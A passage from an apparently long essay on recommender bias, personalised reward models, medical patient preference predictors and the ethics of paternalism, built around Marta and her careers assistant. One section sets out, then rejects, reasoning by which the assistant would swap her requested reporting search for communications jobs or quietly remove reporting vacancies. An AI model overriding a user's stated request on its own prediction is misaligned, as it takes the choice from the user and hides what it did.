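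People can sometimes make sense of an unusual history that a recommender can't. *Recommendation as Generalization* reports that in the MovieLens study mentioned earlier, Krishnan, Narayanashetty and colleagues' *Who predicts better?* (2008), even strangers could predict better than the recommender for atypical profiles. Perhaps a person who sees that someone loves both slasher films and Jane Austen adaptations can think of a reason, whereas a recommender needs other users with the same combination. If so, an assistant that can reason about why Marta likes what she likes might also predict better than one that only looks for matches, though this would need testing on careers.

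### When popular options crowd out the rest

Recommenders also favour whatever many people have already chosen, which is called *popularity bias*. It can result from a precaution against small samples. Suppose the average rating of all jobs is 6. Three former copywriters became court interpreters and rated the job 9 on average, while 300 became communications officers and rated theirs 8. If a recommender multiplies each job's lead over the average by the factor used earlier for small samples, *n*/(*n* + 10), interpreting scores 6.7 and communications 7.9. This precaution is reasonable for most people, but someone just like the three interpreters will never see the job that would suit her best. Few people will then try interpreting, so it will continue to have few ratings.

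In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019) grouped film viewers by how much they liked popular films. They found that many algorithms recommended almost nothing but popular films, even to people who preferred obscure ones. In *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), two methods drew 100% of their recommendations from the most popular category, including for viewers with the most obscure tastes. One simply recommended the most popular films to everyone, but the other was a form of collaborative filtering. Blockbuster fans got recommendations that matched their interests better than other viewers did, but even their match was not good.

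An interest in unpopular things is common. For about 83% of the readers in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022), unpopular books made up at least a fifth of what they had read. Most of the algorithms tested gave less accurate recommendations to readers with niche or varied tastes. Readers with the longest histories tended to have varied tastes, so a long history doesn't guarantee good recommendations.

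Counting how often a system recommends popular items doesn't show how well it serves each person. *Leave No User Behind* (2021) therefore treats *mainstream bias*, or worse service for people with unusual tastes, as a separate problem. It cites evidence that music listeners with non-mainstream tastes are likely to get the worst recommendations.

One remedy is to give some users' data more influence in training. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found that data from very active users with niche tastes were more valuable than data from less active ones, both for niche users and overall. Giving these very active niche users more weight improved recommendations and reduced popularity bias. For careers, this might mean giving more weight to the few people who tried several uncommon jobs and rated them all.

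### Assistants trained on pooled ratings

Training an assistant on everybody's ratings can make it always follow the preference of a small majority. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. Under the usual formula for reward models, direct answers would score higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. An assistant trained only to get the highest score would then always be direct, although 40% of users would prefer caveats. Developers usually limit how far training can change a model, which reduces the effect.

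The mismatches add up when people differ in several ways. Suppose 60% of people also prefer informal answers, 60% prefer short ones, and the three preferences are unrelated. An assistant that follows the majority each time will match all three preferences for only 22% of people (0.6³) and none of them for 6% (0.4³).

Pooling can also hide disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts that three people had labelled as hateful or merely offensive. Its results suggest that models trained on the majority's label become too confident about the posts that divided the labellers. But the study covers a single dataset, and with only three labels per post, a two-to-one split might just mean that one person misread the post. Its suggestion that reward models have the same problem is a hypothesis.

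*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a standard reward model predicts which of two answers a user would prefer. The paper adapted two preference datasets so that some kinds of user were rare. In Personal-LLM, the rare group was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support from others. The model was right 88% of the time for users with common preferences and 57% for the rare group. In DSP, the rare group was three types of user who each made up 5%, and the figures were 79% and 31%.

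The model had learned what most people like, so it picked the answer that users with rare preferences liked better only 31% of the time, much worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Predictions based on the whole crowd failed in a similar way for people with contrary tastes in jokes.

Personalisation didn't always help. GPO, a method that learns a representation of each user, was right only 34% of the time for the rare users on both datasets. Another, P-RLHF, reached about 70% on both. The researchers blame the training objective, which adds up errors over all users, so fitting common preferences reduces the total most. Because they built the imbalance into the data, the results show how inaccurate a reward model can be for people with rare preferences, but not how often this happens in real assistants.

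### Serving several kinds of user

A model can represent several types of user instead of one average user, and work out which type a person resembles. *P-GenRM* (2026) does this with groups of users it calls prototypes, which vary widely in size. Its accuracy was 65.3% when every choice counted equally and 65.2% when every group did, so small groups fared about as well as large ones. At that accuracy, though, the model still misjudges every group fairly often.

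*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) used 1,300 conversations in which people seeking emotional support rated the messages they received. The researchers started with two copies of a model, assigned each user to the copy that gave that user's conversations a higher probability, trained each copy on its own users, and repeated the process. In the best result, the model's score for predicting satisfaction, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.37 to 0.70 for a minority of users who often gave low ratings and from 0.85 to 0.87 for everyone else.

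The researchers picked the best round of sorting using the same data that produced those scores, so the improvement is probably smaller on new users. Much of the improvement also seems to come from learning who tends to be dissatisfied. The model got worse at recognising when the minority were satisfied and when the majority weren't. Both groups gave more high ratings to emotional support than to questions and practical advice, so their tastes weren't opposite. The minority mainly rated more harshly, which calls for predicting lower ratings for them rather than changing the recommendations.

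Zhao and colleagues tested remedies that change how a reward model learns. The simplest gives rare users' choices more weight. Another continues training on rare users' choices alone, producing a specialist model. Their own method, PAFO, uses a specialist for each group and then trains a single model to reproduce the outputs of the specialist for each user's group. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted users' choices.

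| Method | Personal-LLM, rare | Personal-LLM, common | DSP, rare | DSP, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| More weight on rare users | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Specialist in rare users | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

People with rare preferences were not inherently hard to predict, since a specialist model predicted their choices about as accurately as the general model predicted those of people with common preferences. PAFO achieved only part of the specialist model's gain in accuracy, but it improved on P-RLHF for both groups. After training, it needs a history of a person's choices but doesn't need to know which group they belong to.

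Other methods, such as MaxMin-RLHF, explicitly protect the group that a model serves worst. Ordinary training maximises an average, so it can make up for a loss to a small group with a gain to a large one. A *max-min* objective instead looks at the result for each group and maximises the lowest:

choose the model with the highest value of min(accuracy for group 1, accuracy for group 2, …)

By this standard, PAFO is the best of the four on both datasets. On Personal-LLM it narrowly beats the specialist, by 75.0% to 74.5%, because people with common preferences become the worst-served group under the specialist.

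A rule that puts the worst-served group first would allow a ten-point loss for 95% of users in exchange for a one-point gain for the other 5%, as long as the 5% were still the worst served. Zhao and colleagues avoid this trade by looking for changes that help at least one group and harm none. Both approaches require someone to divide people into groups first, and neither protects a person who is unusual within their own group.

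### Unusual tastes and demographic groups

Having rare preferences is different from belonging to a demographic minority. The rare users in *PAFO* were rare because of what they preferred, whatever their age, sex or nationality. Someone from an ethnic group of any size may want what most people want from a job, or something almost nobody else does.

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) cites research showing that recommenders serve people unequally by language, gender and age, as well as by taste. But even when groups differ, a person's group may reveal little about their preferences. Suppose two equally large groups rate reporting on a scale from 0 to 100, their averages differ by 6 points, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 14. Knowing a user's group would then explain about 4% of the variation in ratings. If one person were picked at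 random from each group, the person from the group with the lower average would still give the higher rating 38% of the time.

An assistant that tries to respect group differences can exaggerate them. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) tests for this by training reward models on the preferences of people in particular countries, then measuring their accuracy both on all of a country's choices and on only those that contradict a global model. A model that did well on the contradictory choices but badly overall would have learned an exaggerated version of the country's preferences.

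In the four experiments in *Receiving advice on matters of taste*, participants chose music on other people's recommendations. They were strongly drawn to advisers whose past choices resembled their own, though demographic similarity also influenced their choice of adviser. For an assistant, past choices are usually a better guide than demographics because they are direct evidence of taste.

Demographic facts can also affect a user's chances of getting a job. If newspapers discriminate against people like Marta, the one-in-thirty hiring rate overstates her chances even if her tastes are ordinary. That discrimination would be a reason to help her send more applications or find fairer employers, but it would not be evidence about how much she would enjoy reporting.

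### Giving the user's word more weight

If an assistant knew that Marta was unusual, it could rely more on her own forecast. Suppose it knew that her rating would be 35 points from the mean, but not in which direction. The best weight on her forecast would then be 0.85 instead of 0.49, and the error in predicting her rating would fall from 378 to 191, slightly below the 225 from using her forecast alone.

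It is hard to know which users have unusual preferences. In *Identifying Users with Atypical Preferences to Anticipate Inaccurate Recommendations*, Gras, Brun and Boyer try to identify these users before collaborative filtering gives them bad recommendations. An assistant could use such a warning to adjust how much weight it gives to similar users' outcomes relative to what the user says they want.

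A large gap between Marta's forecast and the average isn't enough to show that her tastes are unusual. If she forecasts 94 for a job that people rate 59 on average, she may have unusual tastes or she may be badly overestimating how much she would like it. When tastes and forecasting errors both follow bell curves, the best weight to give her forecast is the same however large the gap is. If she says she isn't like other people, that is also weak evidence, because Walsh and Ayton's participants seemed to regard themselves as special cases.

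If the assistant mistook an ordinary user for an outlier and used a weight of 0.85, that person's average error would rise from 110 to 167. Since this loss of 57 compares with a gain of 187 for a real outlier, the change is worthwhile only if at least 23% of the people the assistant singles out really are 35 points from the mean. Only about one person in 80 is that far out, so the warning would have to be nearly 20 times better than picking people at random.

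The assistant could look for that kind of evidence in Marta's past by asking which parts of marketing she enjoyed that her colleagues hated, and whether she had expected to enjoy them. If she always volunteered for the four-hour budget meetings and enjoyed them, the average former copywriter's opinion of council meetings is a poor guide to hers.

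## The medical debate on predicting what a patient would want

Marta's assistant can ask her about budget meetings, but a doctor can't ask an unconscious patient whether to restart their heart if it stops, so someone else has to decide. When key medical decisions are due, between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make them, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026).

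Some patients have written an *advance directive*, which states the treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Most haven't, and many directives are too vague to guide the decision. In either case, a *surrogate*, usually a relative, has to make a *substituted judgment*, meaning the choice the patient would have made. If nobody knows the patient well enough to do that, the surrogate goes by the patient's best interests.

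### How well relatives predict

Because someone in a coma can't say whether a surrogate's answer is right, researchers describe imaginary situations to patients who can still decide, and separately ask each surrogate to predict the patient's answers. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 such studies. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates.

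Surrogates correctly predicted what patients would want 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. The evidence on discussion is mixed, though. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 patient-surrogate pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

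A percentage like this can flatter relatives when most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of stroke scenarios, 195 of 200 patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The study therefore used *kappa*, which corrects for chance:

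kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If patients and surrogates each say yes 97.5% of the time, they will agree in about 95.1% of cases by chance. With observed agreement of 96.0%, kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was −0.02 for a scenario about joining one type of clinical trial.

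### A predictor built from surveys

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that estimates what a patient would want from the answers of similar people. They planned to ask a representative sample of adults 110 to 130 questions. Most would be about the respondents, including their age, sex, race, religion, health and experience of intensive care. Respondents would also say whether they would want treatment in 10 to 20 scenarios. Each scenario would specify the respondent's impairment, the burden of treatment, and the possible results, including how likely each was and how long it would last.

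Suppose a 57-year-old woman with a college education is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason and communicate. The model would estimate her wishes from how people's answers about similar cases vary with characteristics such as age and education. Rid and Wendler would use it only when both her wishes and her best interests were unclear. Its prediction could either inform the surrogate's decision or serve as a default that the surrogate would need a reason to reject.

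The evidence for the idea was indirect. In a study of 401 people, the average person's preferences predicted an individual's choices as accurately as their chosen surrogate did. Rid and Wendler reasonably expected a model that also used personal characteristics to do better than both, but nobody had tested this.

### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

Critics objected to predicting an individual's wishes from a group, so Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. This would be a language model further trained on material such as the patient's emails, blog posts and medical records. Patients could also add their answers to imaginary treatment choices while still well. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model what the patient would have wanted.

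Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that the team had not finished a prototype by April 2026. Other researchers have tested parts of the idea. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added personal attitudes. The most accurate model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three predicted better than people's partners did.

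Partners' predictions were right about 58% of the time, according to Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast by a doctor and an AI researcher. Some partners said they didn't know, so the models may have done better partly because they always gave an answer. The podcast also reports that basic facts such as age and sex were more informative than people's values, which weakens the claim that a predictor needs personal data.

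Language models have done about as well, although mostly on artificial data. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 simulated cancer patients from real patients' answers. After seeing 28 of a simulated patient's choices between treatments, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. In a further experiment, accuracy was 53% after five choices and 64% after ten, then levelled off. In a 2026 study of 605 simulated kidney patients, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, GPT-4 reached 80% accuracy after five choices. A statistical model had generated those patients' choices, which may have made them more regular than a real person's.

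*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), however, found that prompting language models with 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney hardly helped them predict that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 76% to 82% of the time, so the decisions contained enough information, but the language models didn't use it well.

Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which AI agents imitated 1,052 people, based on two-hour interviews with them. The agents matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates manage, but the study's 85% is relative to how consistently people answered, so it can't be compared directly with the relatives' score. If people repeated 80% of their own answers,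 an agent that did 85% as well would be right 68% of the time, the same as the relatives.

### Are bare statistics the wrong kind of evidence?

Even an accurate prediction might be the wrong basis for a decision about an individual. In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, Sharadin (2018) compares using such predictors to a standard legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city, and the Red Bus Company runs the other 1%. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to Red Bus.

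To win a civil case, Jane needs to show only that Blue Bus was more likely than not responsible. The odds that it was Blue Bus start at 99 to 1. If the witness is right 80% of the time, the testimony divides those odds by four, leaving about 25 to 1, or a probability of 96%. Yet most American courts would not find against the company. They would want evidence about this particular bus, such as a second witness who saw the Blue Bus name on it.

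In Sharadin's medical version, a woman's advance directive refuses palliative care in exactly her present situation. The hospital calculates that 99.94% of people like her want such care, so it ignores the directive and provides it. Nobody recommends doing this. The woman seems to have a serious complaint, but it is hard to say what it is, because people are sometimes wrong about their own preferences and the statistics may well be more reliable than her directive. And if she wrote the directive only to get the care she prefers, following it when it misstates her preferences would defeat its purpose.

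Sharadin considers two explanations. The first is that the hospital insults the patient's autonomy by treating her preference as a product of her age and sex instead of her own reasons. The second, which he leans towards, is that the hospital only seems disrespectful and there is no real problem. For example, a guest might bring wine to a dinner because the host listens to National Public Radio, whose listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. The host may be offended, but the guest can explain that the radio was merely a clue to what the host would enjoy. Sharadin concludes that if bare statistics trouble someone in court, they should also trouble that person in hospital.

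But courts and hospitals differ in ways that weaken the comparison. A court that finds a company liable is blaming it and making it pay. If market share were enough to establish liability, Blue Bus would pay for every accident involving an unidentified blue bus, and Red Bus would have less reason to drive carefully. A hospital predicting a patient's wishes isn't accusing anyone. It also can't dismiss the case for lack of evidence, because withholding treatment is a decision too. If doctors know nothing else about what a patient wants, ignoring the statistics makes them more likely to get it wrong.

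But the hospital that ignored the directive was also trying to help, and it still seems to have wronged the woman. She would have much the same complaint if it had relied on her husband instead, even if he was right about her wishes 99.94% of the time. If she had never written a directive, most of the complaint would disappear, even if the hospital had used statistics. So she seems to object to the hospital overriding her decision, whatever kind of evidence it used.

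The bus case does show a limit of group statistics. Blue Bus would run 99% of the blue buses no matter whose bus hit Jane, but the witness's report depends at least partly on which bus it was. Similarly, former copywriters' average rating would be 5.9 whether Marta would love reporting or hate it, but her account of the budget meetings would probably differ.

### The patient's reasons

Some critics argue that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding why they want what they want, and that a relative, unlike a model, may understand this from a shared life. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma even if nobody knows why. They add that relatives' low accuracy at predicting patients' wishes suggests they often don't understand the reasons either.

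A personalised predictor could also point to evidence. In an example that Earp and colleagues quote, it finds an email in which a man called John says he would never want to live like a friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. John's family could check that the email exists and decide how much it matters. They should trust the email more than the predictor's own explanation, which may sound convincing without reflecting how it made its prediction.

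*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a personalised predictor has no useful role because people can read any evidence a patient left of their wishes, and without such evidence the model has no basis for a prediction. But the evidence may be hints scattered across twenty years of emails, which no family could read before a decision was due.

Patients' reasons for a choice also affect what a predictor should predict. Some patients refuse a drip only because they are terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues would have the model predict the treatment that fits these patients' deeper values rather than the refusal. That seems kinder, but it makes the predictor harder to test, because the available tests compare predictions with what people say they would choose. It also requires someone to decide which of a patient's choices to disregard.

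### Predicting from race and sex

Rid and Wendler include race and sex in their survey because earlier studies linked both to treatment preferences. But records of past choices can misrepresent these links. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this to historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A model trained on these orders could wrongly predict that a patient who distrusts hospitals wants every possible treatment.

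Even accurate group differences can be a poor reason to treat people differently. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 55% of one group and 45% of an equally large second group want a treatment. A predictor that ignores the groups is right half the time, while one that uses them is right 55% of the time, because it recommends treatment for everyone in the first group and no one in the second. That gain of five percentage points requires opposite recommendations for two groups with similar preferences. If the figures were 70% and 55%, using the groups would change nothing, since the best guess for both would be that the patient wants treatment.

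Developers could leave race out of a model, but a patient's neighbourhood or religion may still provide much of the same information. In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, Sharadin (2019) points out that people can reasonably disagree about which facts a predictor should use and how much weight to give them. Two defensible models could then make opposite predictions for the same patient, and someone would have to choose between them.

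### Matching a choice and respecting it

Annoni argues in BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) that respecting someone's autonomy is more than giving them the "right" treatment. Similarly, if a model could predict a woman's vote with 99% accuracy, an official who used it to fill in her ballot would probably choose her candidate, but she still wouldn't have voted.

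Funer and Hempeler find the same distinction in the work of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who say that an advance directive is an act as well as evidence. A patient who writes one makes a decision, as someone does by signing a will. This answers Sharadin's puzzle about why anyone would want a mistaken directive followed. The woman may have wanted to make the decision herself, not only to get the choice most likely to match her preferences.

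Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy takes more than satisfying a preference, but this limitation applies to relatives' guesses as well as to predictors. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, notes that if autonomy means making one's own decision, neither a relative nor a program can provide it for an unconscious patient. If it means receiving care that fits one's values, a more accurate predictor can help. Annoni sees other reasons to use predictors, such as easing the burden on relatives.

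Patients could decide in advance whether they want a predictor used, though relatives may have their own view. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors, but surrogates generally thought that they, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions were made. They also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care. A job seeker might have a similar worry about an assistant whose developer earned money from particular employers.

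### When the person can answer

Funer and Hempeler set out a widely accepted order of priority in medical ethics for treatment decisions. A capable patient's own decision comes first, followed by wishes the patient expressed earlier, then presumed wishes, and finally best interests. Preference predictors only estimate presumed wishes. Even the predictors' supporters wouldn't use them to replace the decision of a patient who can make one.

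Marta can make her own decision, so most of the case for predictors doesn't apply to her. Predictors are useful because relatives are bad at guessing what a patient would want and the patient can't correct them. The medical tests also measure how well a model predicts what someone would choose, not how satisfied they would be afterwards. A perfect preference predictor for Marta would return "reporting", which she has already said. The former copywriters' ratings are instead about how well the choice would turn out for her, which is closer to judging her best interests. The finding that models outperform relatives is therefore no evidence that those ratings predict her satisfaction better than she does.

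Even a person who can be asked may not have a settled answer. The 2025 paper *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* tested a prototype agent for planning future medical care. While working through five scenarios, nine of the 15 participants changed at least one preference they had given the agent. One of them said the scenarios brought out "minute nuances" that a multiple-choice form would miss. Marta's assistant could likewise ask what she would do if the only offer came from a newspaper forty miles away, or if the job meant working every Saturday.

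A prediction can also give Marta something to correct. Some commentators on the personalised predictor suggested using it to draft an advance directive, which the person would edit and approve while still able to. An assistant could draft Marta's search criteria in the same way, marking which ones she had stated and which it had guessed from similar users. If it wrongly guessed that she wouldn't work evenings, she could delete that line before it excluded any vacancies.

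The assistant is most like a surrogate when it has to act and can't reach the user. Suppose a job application closes at midnight, the form asks for the lowest salary she would accept, and she is asleep. The assistant could estimate a figure from her messages and what other applicants asked for, but a wrong guess might lose her the job or several thousand pounds a year. It would do better to ask her earlier that day what to put on such forms and when to let a deadline pass.

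## Whether a better prediction may override the user

Suppose the former copywriters' ratings really do predict Marta's satisfaction better than she can. She has asked for reporting vacancies, and she is awake and able to answer questions. Her assistant might reason like this:

1. The records predict that Marta would be more satisfied as a communications officer than as a reporter.
2. Predictions from the records are more accurate than Marta's own forecasts.
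3. Therefore the assistant should search for communications jobs instead.

The last step doesn't follow. A neighbour might correctly predict that you would be happier without your car, but that wouldn't entitle them to sell it. The argument needs another premise, either that satisfaction is all that matters in Marta's choice or that the assistant is entitled to pursue her satisfaction when she has asked for something else.

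Few people think satisfaction is all that matters. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we had done them. Someone in the machine would presumably rate it 10 out of 10. Some of the reluctance may come from attachment to the life we already have, but that can't easily explain Marta's wish to cover council meetings for her town's sake.

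Even if satisfaction were all that mattered, a better prediction would show only that Marta was about to make a mistake, and adults are allowed to make mistakes about their own careers. So the argument depends on whether the assistant is entitled to override her choice.

A prediction can be better than Marta's own and still be wrong quite often. By the earlier estimate, even a good model would typically be wrong by about 1.7 points when predicting one person's rating of one job. If its errors for the two jobs are unrelated, it would typically be wrong about the difference by 1.7 × √2, or 2.4 points, which is twice the 1.2-point lead for communications work. If the errors also follow a bell curve, communications work would be the better job for about 69% of people with the same prediction as Marta, so an assistant that switched them all would choose the worse job for 31%. These percentages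 also depend on the 1.2-point lead containing no selection effect.

### The objection from autonomy

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is a reason to argue or even plead with them, but not to compel them. One of his reasons was that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. That reason fails if the records predict Marta's satisfaction more accurately than she does.

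Some of Mill's other grounds concern outcome data directly. He thought it absurd to ignore what other people had learned, but he held that each adult must work out which parts of "recorded experience" apply to them. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. It may be a good guide for most people but not for someone unusual. And a person who does something only because others do it gets no practice at judging and choosing. Better records would help with the narrowness, and more similar users would help an unusual person. But however good the records are, Marta gets no practice if the assistant decides for her.

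This matters little in small decisions, since letting a travel agent pick a seat doesn't weaken anyone's judgement. It matters more in a career, because Marta will later have to decide whether to stay in the job, and that will be easier if she knows why she took it.

Joel Feinberg's objection in *Harm to Self* (1986) applies whether or not overriding a person would benefit them. He compared a person's authority over their own life to a nation's sovereignty. A country keeps the right to govern itself even if a neighbour would govern it better, and on this view Marta keeps the right to run her job search even if the assistant would run it better. Feinberg understood sovereignty as all or nothing, so it protects trivial decisions as firmly as important ones. Critics find it hard to believe that a very large benefit could never justify a tiny interference.

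Feinberg allowed interference when a choice isn't really voluntary, for example because the person lacks an important fact. He called this *soft paternalism*. Mill gave the example of a traveller about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an official may hold him back, because the traveller doesn't want to fall in the river.

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a risk is worth taking. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg imagined a patient who asks for a drug that the doctor thinks is harmful. If the patient says it is harmless, the two disagree about medicine, and the doctor knows more. If the patient agrees that it is harmful but thinks the pleasure is worth the risk, the doctor's medical knowledge doesn't settle whether the patient is right. Similarly, Marta is mistaken if she thinks that one reporting application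 in three leads to an offer, but not if she knows the figure is one in thirty and wants to try anyway.

The 5.9 is harder to classify, because it is a fact about other people and only uncertain evidence about her. But if she doesn't know about it, the assistant can tell her. A job search takes months, so the assistant has time to do this, unlike Mill's official, who had no time to warn anyone.

Gerald Dworkin, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because it will do them good. Telling Marta about the 7.1 isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't interfere with her liberty or autonomy. Quietly removing reporting jobs from her search results meets all three conditions, even though it involves no force.

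The condition about consent means that Marta can authorize the assistant to overrule her in some cases. An earlier article by Dworkin, *Paternalism* (1972), gives the example of Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Dworkin suggested that sensible people might agree to some interference in advance, as insurance against their own lapses. If Marta told the assistant to hold any resignation letter she writes after 9 p.m. until the next morning, it would be overruling her on her own instructions.

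### The case for overriding

Sarah Conly defends compulsion in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people often choose poor means to their own ends, so stopping them can serve what they value. A ban on cigarettes, for instance, needn't disrespect smokers' values, because most smokers also want to live long and healthy lives. If Marta wants to be a reporter only because she expects to enjoy it, an assistant that steered her into a job she would enjoy more would serve her own end.

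The argument is much stronger for cigarettes than for careers. Nearly everyone wants to be healthy, and smoking seriously harms very many people. People want quite different things from their work, and in this case the assistant would be wrong about three people in ten. Conly herself requires that an interference work and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003) makes a milder case. A cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the line, and whatever it puts there will sell better, so it might as well be something good for people. An assistant also has to put some vacancy at the top of the list, but it can rank vacancies by how well they fit Marta's request. The lack of a neutral order is a reason to choose the order carefully, but it doesn't justify ignoring what she asked for.

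Sunstein has since applied these ideas to algorithms in *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), which argues that AI could help people who lack information or make predictable errors, such as car buyers who pay too little attention to fuel costs. He calls the harms that people do to their future selves *internalities*. Advice fitted to each person partly answers the old objection to paternalism that one rule can't suit everyone. Sunstein still wants people to keep a high degree of freedom to choose, because they care about different things. He also warns that companies could use such tools to exploit people's errors, and that the algorithms may themselves be biased. His argument is a good reason to give Marta advice, but he doesn't extend it to disregarding her answer.

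Another reason for caution is that so many people use the same assistant. A careers counsellor with a mistaken theory about journalism misdirects a few dozen clients, but a popular assistant with the same theory could misdirect every copywriter who asks. It would also damage the evidence it relies on. Mill valued "experiments of living" because people learn from those who try something unusual. If assistants steered everyone away from reporting, few new reporters would rate the work, and the 5.9 would stay in the records even if newspapers became much better employers.

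### Choices that change the chooser

Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off by their own standards. This goal is difficult to apply if a choice changes those standards. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that teach a person what something is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what the person cares about. In her most vivid example, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they say that life as a vampire is wonderful and that no human could understand it. Her main real example is having a child.

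People usually make big decisions by imagining each future and asking how much they would like it. Paul argues that this can't work for a transformative choice, because people can't imagine the future accurately and would judge it by values they don't yet have. Paul also describes a woman who has always wanted a child but decides against having one only because she reads research suggesting that parents are less satisfied. Paul finds relying on other people's reports in this way very strange, since the woman seems to have given up deciding for herself how to live. Paul suggests that people should instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like.

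Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can have good evidence of how valuable an experience will be without knowing what it is like. If every former copywriter rated reporting 2 out of 10, Marta would have a reason to avoid it, even though she can't imagine the job. It also isn't clear why using such evidence would make her less the author of her life. She would still decide how similar those people are to her and how much their ratings should count. She loses authorship if the assistant makes those judgements without telling her, so Paul's worry is a stronger objection to overriding Marta than to informing her.

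Later satisfaction can also be a misleading reason for a choice. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), Elizabeth Harman considers parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. If they decide against it and the child grows up deaf, they will love the person the child becomes and be glad of their decision. But they would also be glad if they chose the implant, so their predicted gladness doesn't favour either decision. Similarly, communications officers may be glad they didn't become reporters partly because they have become people who like communications work.

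Random assignment wouldn't fully solve this problem. Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy point out in *Transformative Treatments* (2018) that if a treatment changes people radically enough, those who had it are no longer comparable with those who didn't, even if they were chosen at random. If researchers randomly sent copywriters into the two jobs, the two groups might end up rating their jobs by different standards.

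Richard Pettigrew's answer, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), is to give weight to both a person's present values and their later ones. Here is a simple version with invented ratings:

| | By Marta's present values | By the values she would have after two years in that job |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 9 | 6 |
| Communications | 5 | 8 |

value of a job = *w* × rating by present values + (1 − *w*) × rating by later values

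If *w* is 0.5, reporting scores 7.5 and communications 6.5. If *w* is 0.2, communications scores 7.4 and reporting 6.6. They tie when *w* is one third. The records can help estimate the right-hand column, but they can't show how much weight Marta should give to her future self's view. An assistant that goes only by later ratings sets *w* to zero without asking her.

Moving from marketing to local news is a much smaller change than becoming a vampire. Marta already interviews people and writes to deadlines, and she could spend a week with a reporter before applying. So she can probably imagine more of the job than Paul's argument implies, though she may not foresee how several years of covering inquests would change her.

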